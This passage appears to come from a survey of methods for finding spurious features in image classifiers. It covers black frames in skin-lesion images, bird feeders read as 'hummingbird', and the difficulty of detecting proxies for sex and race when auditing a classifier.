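Besides using noise to see what happens when a feature is harder to see, one can add the feature to pictures that lack it. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) does this with a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its method, GEBI, extends SpRAy, which groups pictures by their heat maps. SpRAy may group a picture that has a ruler at the bottom with one that has an unusual part of the lesion there, because both heat maps light up in the same place. GEBI therefore reduces each picture to ten numbers and its heat map to twenty, joins the two lists, and clusters the pictures by the combined list.

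It produced four groups. Two seemed to reflect how the lesions looked, a third contained pictures with black frames, and the fourth contained mostly light lesions, often with a ruler. The researchers suspected the frames and rulers, so they pasted each into pictures of 884 lesions. For comparison, they also pasted in red circles, which do not occur in the original collections.

| Added feature | Average change, malignant lesions (points) | Average change, benign lesions (points) |
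|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.77 | 32.04 |
| Ruler | 2.21 | 1.23 |
| Red circle | 2.27 | 1.50 |

Adding the frame changed the prediction from benign to malignant for 197 lesions, or 22 per cent, usually without covering any of the lesion. Adding the ruler changed the output no more on average than adding a circle the network had never seen, so the suspicion about the ruler was largely unfounded. An auditor who relied on the clusters alone would have reported both features. Other researchers had already suspected black frames, so GEBI's main contribution here was to measure their effect.

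### Features that trigger a class on their own

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use a stricter standard in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful if the network predicts the class from a picture that shows the feature without the object. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful feature if the network labels a picture of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

They multiplied each of a robust network's features by its weight for a class. Principal component analysis then found the combinations that vary most among the class's training pictures. The class score becomes a sum with one term per combination:

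score = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

For each of the 128 most variable combinations, a program started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximize α. A person then examined the ten combinations whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the results, leaving 322 harmful features in 233 classes.

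Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed examples with real photographs. Four networks labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird" and graffiti without trains "freight car". Some pictures of bees on a feeder were also labelled "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. Singla and Feizi's method had missed the feeder. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to the same network, the five neurons that Singla and Feizi would inspect showed similar groups of hummingbird pictures, while the combinations showed more varied ones.

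They also built a test set with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. A network's score is the chance that it gives a real picture of the class a higher probability than a picture with only the feature. The robust network scored 0.630, where 0.5 would mean it could not tell the two kinds of picture apart. ConvNeXt-L, a newer CNN, scored 0.803, or 0.910 when first trained on a larger collection of images. These scores are probably lower than they would be on typical pictures, because every photograph had already fooled at least two of four networks.

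A simple repair sets α to zero whenever a spurious combination would raise the score. This improved the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent.

Recent methods automate more of the search. *UNBOX* (2026) works without a network's activations or training data. It reports that typing scenes trigger "space bar" whether or not the key is visible, which agrees with what crowd workers found for that class. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a language model to propose a bias, such as a preference for white dogs, write code to test it, and revise the list of hypotheses.

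### From dog collars to sex and skin colour

Most of this evidence concerns objects and backgrounds, and the tests rely on isolating the suspected feature or adding it to an image. A feeder can be photographed without a hummingbird, and a frame can be pasted around a lesion, but a person's sex can't be photographed separately from the person. For the hospital classifier, an equivalent test would use pictures of long-haired doctors, which show the suspected feature without the class "nurse". Counting how many of these the network labels "nurse" is an ordinary comparison of error rates.

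Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss signals with no specific location in an image, such as gender and race, because neither heat maps nor amplified pictures show them clearly. Another problem is that they asked workers whether a feature was part of the main object. A nurse's hair and skin are part of the nurse, so workers who followed the instructions would have approved the features an auditor is looking for. The hair detector stood out in the Microsoft study because hair has nothing to do with seat belts, but it would look normal in a portrait of a nurse.

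Proxies can also be too diffuse to notice. According to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, earlier research found that pictures of women often have warmer hues and pictures of men cooler ones. A reader who saw a tree split on warm colours would probably think of lighting rather than gender.

Even clearly irrelevant features may not bother people. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed participants a simulated AI that judged whether people trespassing on a railway were in danger. To explain each decision, the AI displayed other pictures it treated as similar. If these all had the same background, the background had influenced the decision. Participants rated the AI more highly when the pictures agreed on relevant features, such as the person's distance from the tracks. They generally did not mind when the pictures also agreed on the background, and sometimes preferred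 it. An auditor told to look for sex discrimination would presumably be more alert to long hair than these participants were to the background, but the experiment did not test that.

Some work on error groups does involve sex. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that first predict a list of concepts and then compute the label from them. It groups the classifiers' mistakes by the concepts involved. The test on CelebA used sex as the label and the other 39 attributes as concepts, and the task was to recover two groups known to cause errors: blond men, and women with heavy make-up. Of the ten most typical pictures in the best-matching group, 84 to 92 per cent belonged to the correct group, depending on how the classifier was trained, compared with 63 to 64 per cent for Domino on the same classifiers.

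The explanations differed even more. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's explanation was "man" and that of another tool, Bias-to-Text, was "native". Both tools take their words from models trained on text and images, and an auditor who trusted either would have investigated the wrong people. Konforti and colleagues avoid this by using the classifier's own concepts, but their method needs complete and accurate concept labels and a classifier built around them, and the hospital's classifier is not built that way.
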